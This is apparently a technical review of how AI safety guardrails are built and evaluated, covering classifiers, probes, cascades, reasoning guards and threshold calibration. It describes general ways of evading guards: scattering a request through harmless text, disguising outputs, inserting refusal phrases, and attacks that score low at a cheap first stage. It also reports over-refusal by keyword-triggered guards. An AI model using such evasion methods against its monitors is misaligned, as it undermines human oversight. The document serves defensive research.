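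The audit measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random violation above a random permitted case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LPG scored 0.535. A general-purpose model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. The reasoning test covered only 40 templates and one prompt, so it is better evidence that the task can be solved than that reasoning guards are reliable. The audit did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers.

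Giving a new policy to a guard trained on fixed categories may also have little effect. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), replacing Llama Guard 4's categories with the benchmark's own policy raised the guard's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.928 on harmful tasks split into smaller requests. Its AUROC stayed at 0.80 on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

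One possible fix is to train on examples in which the policy changes but the content doesn't. *SingGuard* (2026) pairs each training example with the full set of rules, part of the set, a single rule or a reworded version, and updates the label to match. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what AI agents did. Some of its training pairs change a permission or an exception in the policy and keep the record the same, while others keep the policy and change the agent's actions.

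The researchers started from Qwen3Guard and tested the resulting model on AdaptiveSafety, their own set of 1,000 examples, and DynaBench, a test set from DynaGuard's developers.

| Guard | How it gets its policy | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Fixed categories | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| DynaGuard 8B | Reads the policy | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard 4B | Reads the policy | 89.3% | 71.8% |

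The training clearly helped, but each policy-reading guard did best on its own developers' test. High scores on DynaBench may also reflect something other than following rules. Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple model based on word counts could reach an AUROC of 0.982 on that test without seeing the policy.

For now, a trained classifier looks like the safer choice for a small number of severe risks with fairly stable rules. A policy-reading guard makes more sense where every operator needs different rules or the rules change weekly. Its operator should keep paired tests, in which one rule allows a piece of content and another bans the same content, and run them after every edit to the policy.

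### From a policy to a training set

To train a classifier, the developer has to turn the policy into thousands of labelled examples. The process has six main steps:

1. **List the allowed classes as well as the prohibited ones.** HaloGuard's developers gave every harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart. Under the cybersecurity policy, the counterpart of developing malware could be analysing it. If a sensitive topic has only harmful examples, the classifier may learn that the topic itself is prohibited.

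2. **Generate examples for each class.** The Qwen Team collected a few prompts for each category and had language models write more, sometimes giving them a keyword to include. Models with safety training rarely write harmful responses, so the team got those from base models, which have not had that training. The final dataset has more than 1.19 million examples, including some that people labelled.

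3. **Vary the wording and the language.** The team machine-translated examples into 15 more languages and checked the translations with software, a language model and human reviewers. Chinese and English still make up almost half of the data. Developers should translate harmless examples as well as harmful ones, or the classifier may learn to distrust a language.

4. **Add hard negatives.** These harmless look-alikes show the classifier where the boundary is, and writing them can expose gaps in the policy, because two people may disagree about whether an example is allowed.

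5. **Check the labels.** The Qwen Team had several models vote on each safety label and compared the results with human labels, reaching an F1 score above 90%. It then used models trained on one half of the data to correct the other half, which raised the guard's average scores by about 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Labels of this quality may be good enough for training, but they contain too many errors to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.05%.

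6. **Hold out whole classes for testing.** If a developer splits examples at random, close variants of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets. Feng, Ding and colleagues kept related variants together. The test in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, uses policy definitions that the guard did not see in training, and checks whether its verdict on the same image changes when the policy does.

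Sadhu and colleagues built an activation probe from about ten pairs of examples per data source. Its average AUROC was 0.849 on the sources used for calibration and 0.728 on held-out sources. When they held out all the general safety data, or all the regulatory compliance data, the probe did no better than guessing on the held-out data. Performance might drop less for a classifier with more training data, but testing it only on familiar sources would not show the size of the drop.

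The Qwen Team's report pairs the question "How to make a bomb" with the hard negative "How to make a cake", so that the classifier doesn't treat "make" as dangerous. But the classifier can still tell the two apart by the word "bomb" alone. A question about how the police make a bomb safe would be a harder negative, because it contains both words.

Each HaloGuard pair matches a harmful example with a harmless version that keeps the topic and the alarming words and changes only the intent. The developers produced 155,769 harmless versions based on nine kinds of legitimate purpose, with a rule against including operational detail. Developers can later add examples from mistakes the guardrail makes in use.

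### Classifiers that react to keywords

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but doesn't make an exchange harmful. Keywords are the most familiar example. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security expert Matt Suiche complained that requests for secure code went to a weaker model and that the blocking "seems to be keyword based". Secure coding is on Anthropic's benign list, so these blocks did not come from the published categories. Keyword matching may be the cause, but Fable's large safety margin could also produce these blocks.

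Controlled tests provide stronger evidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injection attacks. IBM's Granite guard flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none with one word and four with three. The numbers are small, but WildGuard also became more likely to flag a prompt as the number of these words increased.

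The study's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts. ShieldGemma also flagged none, but it had some of the lowest average scores on English prompts in the Qwen Team's comparison, so it may flag too little in general.

Training on harmless examples can also leave part of the shortcut in place. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) used 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override" to test two defences that developers train into the main model. A model with one of these defences, StruQ, refused 70% to 71% of the texts, including a note about ignoring blank space when comparing files.

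The second defence, SecAlign, included training on harmless security documents. The model refused 3.3% to 6.7% of the ordinary texts, but 45% to 65% of those about security. The suspicious words still triggered refusals, but now mostly when they appeared with security terms.

These were not separate guardrails, but a classifier could learn the same combination. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) suggests training on harmless examples that look like attacks, but leaves open how this would affect the balance between stopping attacks and allowing harmless requests. Developers who add such examples should therefore test the classifier on new topics and check that it still catches as large a share of attacks.

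### Classifiers that treat refusals as proof of safety

The keyword shortcut mostly causes over-blocking, but another shortcut makes guards miss harmful responses. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that some guards call a response safe if it contains a phrase that sounds like a refusal, even when the rest is harmful.

The cause is probably how developers collect responses. They often get safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful ones from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts have the label "unharmful". In another, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals have the label "harmful". Training on such data does little to teach a classifier to use the text that follows a refusal.

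To test this, Feng, Zang and colleagues added refusal phrases to harmful responses without changing the original text. They tried three phrases on each response and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals. The table shows failures as a share of 282 harmful responses for five of the nine guards they tested.

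| Guard | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences | Refusal phrases after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% | Not repaired |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% | Not repaired |

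WildGuard caught 67% of the unaltered harmful responses, but it would catch only about 30% against someone who could try all three refusal phrases. The refusal phrases barely affected the two guards trained on Aegis2 data. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses, many of which explain the harm or offer other help instead of just refusing, so a refusal phrase is a less reliable sign of safety in that data. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the data made the difference.

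The error can be repaired without retraining the whole guard. The researchers used 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had changed the verdict, along with ordinary refusals and answers, to find the parts of the network that produced the error. They then switched those parts off, disabling between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 score on unaltered responses fell only from 75.3% to 75.0%. The repair also reduced failures on two other datasets.

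It worked less well for the GuardReasoner models, and it leaves the training data unbalanced. A developer who is still building a training set can correct the imbalance by adding harmful responses that contain refusal phrases and safe responses that contain none.

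## Choosing what the guardrail reads and how it decides

Developers with the same training examples can still build very different guardrails. They have to decide whether a classifier reads the user's input, the response or both, whether it works from text or from the guarded model's activations, and whether one classifier or several make the decision. Anthropic has published results for successive versions of one design, which show how each choice affected resistance to attacks, over-blocking and cost.

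### Separate classifiers for the input and the output

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the input and another for the output. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the classifiers guarded, and chose thresholds that favoured robustness. This prototype was very hard to get past, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical use.

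The company then paid outsiders to look for flaws in it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none succeeded. On a sample of their prompts, the model produced harmful answers about 14% of the time with only its trained refusals, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

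To reduce over-blocking, Sharma and colleagues wrote a longer list of allowed topics, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. They also switched to a smaller base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to reduce cost. This version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, but raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%.

The 0.38 figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that the increase was not statistically significant. The policy in that test also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

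People who asked about chemistry were much more likely to trigger a false alarm. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. In a sample of real users' chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on the exam questions at the same level of robustness, so some of the false alarms probably occurred because small classifiers handle advanced chemistry poorly.

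Adding examples of allowed topics also improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, according to Sharma and colleagues. This is probably because a classifier with fewer false alarms can use a lower threshold and so catch more attacks.

A classifier that scored the output at every token was less accurate than one that predicted a one-word verdict, but better suited to stopping an answer partway through. In a simulation with 10,000 responses to attacks, the token-by-token classifier stopped the text too late in 117 cases.

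### Reading the response together with its input

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system. It held for five days before four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of whom used a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues later identified two general weaknesses in the design. An attacker could make the input look safe by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or make the output look safe by getting the model to disguise its answer.

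Attacks like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues' solution was the exchange classifier described earlier, which reads the response together with the input. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together, and a disguised answer is easier to spot beside the question that set up the disguise. They found that their existing input classifier worked well without special training when they gave it the response too.

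The measure of robustness was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. The one attack that beat the exchange classifier on all eight questions took 100 hours to develop, while the four that did so against the pair took 27 hours on average.

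### Screening cheaply before looking closely

The exchange classifier's extra cost came from using a larger model to read every response. Most of those responses were harmless, so much of the extra computing was wasted. A cascade, which sends only suspicious cases to the expensive classifier, avoids this. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gave the cost as

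total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two

where f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second stage. They ignored harmful traffic because there is so little of it.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built in 2026, the second stage cost about three times as much as the first and received about 10% of traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit, then

total cost = 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units

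The first stage accounts for 1 of the 1.3 units, or 77% of the total. Running the second stage on everything would take 3 units, about 2.3 times as much as the cascade. Sending even fewer cases to the second stage could save at most another 0.3 units, so a developer who wants a much larger saving has to make the first stage use less.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from a newer base model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and more efficient software. The new second stage on its own was three times cheaper than the old exchange classifier, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. That is less than the 2.3 calculated above, so the rounded inputs may leave out some of the costs of running two stages.

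A simple cascade also removes many of the first stage's false alarms, because the guardrail blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests and the second flags 0.5% of those, the guardrail blocks 0.05% of all harmless requests.

The same multiplication applies to recall. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that if an attacker can reliably get a low score from the weak first stage, the stronger classifier never receives the attack.

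In red-teaming, the cascade resisted attack about as well as the exchange classifier, with five high-risk vulnerabilities found in 569,000 queries. No participant in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### How a linear probe works

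To make the first stage cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation probe. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

s(t) = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and s(t) is the raw score. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a negative score gives less.

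Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to score every token, and one flag ends the response, so the guardrail has many chances to make a mistake. Responses in Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged about 600 tokens. If each token had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false flag, the guardrail would cut off about 6% of harmless responses of that length. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure would differ.

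The first remedy is to average the scores over a window of recent tokens. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the average of the last 16:

avg(t) = [s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − 15)] / 16

Suppose one token in a harmless answer scores +10 and the 15 around it each score −2. On its own, that token would give a probability above 99.9% and stop the response. Averaging all 16 scores gives −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%. A harmful passage usually produces high scores over many consecutive tokens, so its average stays high. In tests, a 16-token window worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

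When in use, the system replaces the window with a moving average that gives the newest token the most weight, so it stores only one number per response instead of the last 16 scores.

The second remedy concerns training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, yet even a harmful response may begin with several harmless sentences. Suppose two responses share the same harmless opening, but only one goes on to explain something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, because the same words are labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe would then come close to flagging many harmless responses at their first sentence.

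Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position in the exchange its own weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = sum over t of weight(t) × error(t)

weight(t) = e^(avg(t)/τ) / sum over all positions u of e^(avg(u)/τ)

The error at each position is the usual cross-entropy, −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. The parameter τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

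For example, if there are only two positions and the probe gives them average scores of −3 and +3, their weights are about 0.002 and 0.998.

| Label of the whole exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.55 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is now barely penalized for its low score on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the second position is a false alarm, and the penalty for the exchange roughly doubles. The probe can therefore keep giving a harmless opening a low score until there is evidence of harm. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe's results, and using both worked best.

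### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and their text classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe let through fewer attacks than the first-stage text classifier from the cascade and nearly as few as the one based on Haiku 4.5, which is about three times larger. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A developer who calibrated the probe only on everyday conversations could miss this extra over-blocking, because few of those conversations involve scientific questions.

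Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. This seems to be because the probe makes different mistakes from the Haiku-based classifier. Their scores on attacks matched less closely than the two text classifiers' scores did. The researchers chose the weights in each average using the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

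The final production system uses the probe in both stages. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of exchanges went to the second stage. The probe uses almost no compute and the second stage still uses about 3 units, so the earlier formula gives a total of roughly 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. That is about one-eighth of the previous cascade's 1.3 units, the same reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4.

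### What the comparison between versions can support

The table compares the four versions. The first row is a more recent build of the original two-classifier design, so its figures differ from those published in 2025.

| Version | Guarded model | Cost (first row = 100) | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
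| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The fall in cost is the most reliable result because it is large and the design explains most of it. The results in the other two columns are less reliable because something besides the classifiers changed at every step.

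The guarded model changed between the first two versions. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The exchange classifier and the cascade guarded the same model, but the red-teaming changed between them. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. The production system faced the same revised programme as the cascade but guarded a different model. The last vulnerability rate comes from a single successful attack, so it could easily have been twice as high or zero.

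The refusal rates come from different models' users at different times, so they are hard to compare. For example, the developers set each of the first two versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but one's refusal rate on live traffic was almost twice the other's. The production system had a higher refusal rate than the exchange classifier and the cascade, but the table can't show whether the probe or the traffic caused this.

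Anthropic's public summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals among 5,000 Claude.ai conversations under a chemical-weapons policy, and the 0.05% is the share of Sonnet 4.5 traffic that a system with a different policy flagged while running silently. Compared with the newer build of the original design, the drop is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. All of these rates depend on policies far narrower than the original biology rules for Fable 5.

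The test on 7,000 saved exchanges is a fairer comparison than red-teaming because every classifier faced the same attacks at the same nominal refusal rate. However, attackers could adapt to the probe only in red-teaming, where conditions changed along the way. Both tests favour the combined system, so the improvement is credible, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Probes on inputs longer than their training data

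Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their saved test set to at most 20,000 tokens. People who use AI models for programming can send far longer inputs, and Kramár and colleagues found that length alone can make a probe fail. They trained most of their probes for Gemini on short prompts, then tested them on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code.

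As the first section described, averaging over the whole input can hide a short harmful passage, while using the highest token scores can flag too many harmless inputs. A longer input has more chances of a high score by accident. Google DeepMind's solution resembles Anthropic's window. The probe calculates a weighted average for every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest one:

score = highest value over all windows of (sum of α(j) × v(j)) / (sum of α(j))

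Here v(j) measures how harmful token j appears, and α(j) is the weight the probe has learned to give it. Long surrounding text no longer dilutes a harmful passage, and a single odd token is less likely to cause a flag.

The table compares this probe with some of the alternatives. The last column is the weighted error described earlier.

| Classifier | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised short attacks missed | Weighted error |
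|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The fourth probe weighs tokens across the whole input, and training it on long inputs largely solved the length problem. But that training cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs, because the activations for million-token inputs don't fit in the chips' memory. The windowed probe had almost the same overall error without any long training examples, so it is much cheaper to retrain, which matters if the developer has to retrain it often.

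Neither approach reliably caught disguised attacks. For the third column, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attack requests as part of a story. The windowed probe missed 42.5% of these and 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. A probe can handle one kind of unfamiliar input well and another badly, so a developer needs to test each kind separately.

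They also built a cascade with two thresholds instead of one. The probe allows inputs with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more expensive to run. With about 8% of inputs going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. But as in Anthropic's cascade, a disguised attack that gets a very low score never reaches the second stage.

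The study covers only probes on users' inputs, so it does not test whether the same designs can stop a harmful response partway through.

### Guards that reason before they decide

All the trained classifiers above produce a score directly. Other guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Several developers have reported good results with these guards, but they usually also changed the base model, the training data or the training method, so it is hard to tell whether the reasoning helped.

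Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, isolated the effect of reasoning by training the same model in two ways on 127,465 examples, each with labels and a written explanation. One version learned to write the explanation and then the labels, while the other learned to give only the labels. Na compared their F1 scores on public tests of harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

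| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | Not tested | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model and made T5 much worse. Na gives the T5 result less weight because the loss may come from the way that model generates text. The third model is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs scores without writing anything. It scored slightly higher than the 82.05 of GuardReasoner-1B, a published reasoning guard trained on the same examples. Na estimates that the encoder needs about 100 times less computing, mainly because a reasoning guard generates its explanation token by token.

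Two further tests suggest that the explanations added so little because most verdicts were fixed before the reasoning guard wrote its reasons. When Na had the guard write several explanations for each input and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. The confidence of a probe on the guard's activations was also about 0.67 both near the start of the explanation and at the end.

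The difference was largest when Na limited false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning guard only 10.1%. After writing an explanation, the reasoning guard gives nearly every input a score close to 0 or 1, which leaves few useful places to set a strict threshold. The encoder's result is also not good enough for a large chatbot, because a 1% false-positive rate is 20 times that of Anthropic's production system, and the encoder would catch even less harmful content at a stricter setting.

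Na's experiment trained only small models, tested them on standard public datasets, and included no attackers who tried to adapt to the guards. Most of the texts were short or had their important content early, and the encoder needed only the first 512 tokens to match GuardReasoner-1B. A guard that read only those tokens would miss anything harmful later in a long document. The encoder also had newer pretraining than the Llama model, so only the comparisons within a row isolate the effect of reasoning.

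The best evidence for reasoning comes from guards that must apply rules they are given at run time. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on a list of written rules, its F1 score was 26.9% without reasoning and 55.1% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also helped in their rule-deletion test and on Sadhu and colleagues' paired templates. These tasks require several steps, whereas Na's guards could learn one fixed definition of harm during training. The results are compatible with Na's, since Na expects reasoning to help with policies whose rules interact.

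There is also some evidence that reasoning helps on unfamiliar data. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* trained its reasoning guard, ARBITER, on one dataset, Aegis 2.0, and tested it on two others, where it outperformed all the published guards in the comparison. Those guards had different base models and training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as Na's experiment does.

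ARBITER's successor, LR-GUARD, replaces the written explanation with internal numerical representations. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that LR-GUARD had higher F1 scores than ARBITER in two of three tests on familiar data and four of six on unfamiliar data. If the benefit comes from training on explanations, a guard may be able to keep it without writing one for every request.

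A written explanation can still help a human reviewer decide whether a flag was correct, but it is reliable only if the verdict follows from it. *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that most studies check only the final verdict, and recommends testing whether the explanation applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict agrees with the explanation. Without those checks, a reviewer may trust a convincing explanation that had no effect on the decision.

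For a fixed policy and heavy traffic, a probe or small classifier is the better starting point. A reasoning guard makes more sense as a second stage, for cases where several rules interact or someone needs an explanation. It can still use most of the compute. If it uses 100 times as much compute per request as the first stage and receives 5% of traffic, the average request takes 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 times the first stage's compute, and the reasoning guard accounts for 83% of that. Sending it 1% of traffic would reduce the average to 2 times, but the first stage would have to decide many more of the difficult cases alone.

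## Setting the threshold and choosing what a flag does

Developers should choose the threshold and the response to a flag together, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. A false alarm that ends the conversation hurts the user much more than one that passes the question to a slightly weaker model, so a guardrail with the milder response can use a lower threshold.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

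Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless exchange and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The guardrail should therefore act when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the cut-off is a 1 in 1,001 chance that the request is harmful, or about 0.1%. The guardrail should therefore refuse a request even if only two in every 1,000 requests like it are harmful. If a gentler response makes a false alarm only a fifth as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.02%.

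The second figure holds only if the gentler response prevents as much harm as a refusal. If it prevents 90% of the harm instead, its cut-off rises slightly, to 0.2 / (0.2 + 900), or 0.022%. Refusal then becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.8%, because the remaining 10% of the harm outweighs the extra annoyance. A guardrail with both responses needs two thresholds. It allows exchanges when p is below 0.022%, uses the gentler response up to 0.8% and refuses above that.

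*NEXUS* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that use tools. It sets a cost of 0 for allowing a plan, 0.1 for revising it, 0.3 for asking for confirmation and 1 for blocking it. The position of the thresholds made no difference on the paper's small synthetic validation set because other signals caught every unsafe plan, so the experiment can't show how much the graded costs help.

Nobody can measure precisely how bad a miss or a false alarm is, but a developer can use the rule in reverse to find the relative weight a threshold gives them. If one in 10,000 exchanges just above the threshold is harmful, the threshold weights a miss about 10,000 times as heavily as a false alarm. This check uses only exchanges near the threshold, because precision across all flags, which was about 2% in the earlier base-rate example, is usually higher.

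Some common ways of setting a threshold involve hidden assumptions about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of recall and specificity. This gives the miss rate and the false-positive rate equal weight. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, equal weight makes sense only if a miss is about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 1,000 times as bad, the chosen threshold would block far too much. The paper's alternative is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. That misses nothing in the test data, but a single mislabelled example could lower the threshold a long way, and there is no guarantee that it would catch new attacks.

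Others keep the usual threshold of 0.5 or choose the one with the best F1 score. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for two guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, so 0.5 was a poor default for them even by that measure. F1 also ignores how much harm a missed attack does compared with a wrongly blocked request, and what the rest of the system does. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) points out that the threshold with the best F1 may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusals. Flagging a request at the input prevents no harm if the guarded model would have refused it anyway.

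### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires the probability that an exchange is harmful, but a classifier's score may not match that probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often exchanges are harmful, so that 70% of exchanges that score 0.7 are harmful.

Even a classifier that is calibrated on its test data will give scores that are too high in service, because harmful exchanges are much rarer there. If the two kinds of exchange otherwise look the same in both places, the correction is

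odds in service = odds on test data × (odds of harm in service / odds of harm in test data)

Suppose half the exchanges in the test data are harmful, but only one in 100,000 is harmful in service. A score of 0.99 then means a 99% probability of harm on the test data, but only about 0.1% in service. The 0.1% cut-off therefore corresponds to a threshold of 0.99 on the raw score, and the 0.02% cut-off to about 0.95. A developer who entered 0.001 as the raw threshold would flag a huge number of harmless exchanges.

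These thresholds lie at the top of the scale, where guard models tend to be least trustworthy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 public datasets and measured their expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. An error above 10% usually counts as poor. The best guard on prompts, WildGuard, averaged 14.4%, and the best on responses, MD-Judge, averaged 11.4%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

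Calibration error also varied widely with the data. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so its verdicts were mostly right but its confidence scores were unreliable. When it judged responses to jailbreaks, its calibration error ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which model had written them. A developer who replaces the guarded model may therefore have to recalibrate the guardrail, even if the guardrail itself has not changed.

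Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides a guard's raw scores by a constant, which makes extreme probabilities less extreme without changing their order. Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias on an empty input and adjusts for it. It reduced the original Llama Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8%, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling was less risky and worked better on responses, but the improvements were mostly small.

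Later work has produced better-calibrated scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. In the same study, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. Na found the same problem with strict thresholds, and no choice of threshold can fix it. *Safety Reconstructed* also counts wrong verdicts made with more than 90% confidence. Its own guard made few of these, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more despite being one of the most accurate guards.

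Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail on unfamiliar data. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy in which the guard decides confident cases itself and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that the guard would decide 80% of cases, but without calibration training it decided only 34% to 42% on three unseen benchmarks. About three times as many cases would have needed review as the developer had planned for.

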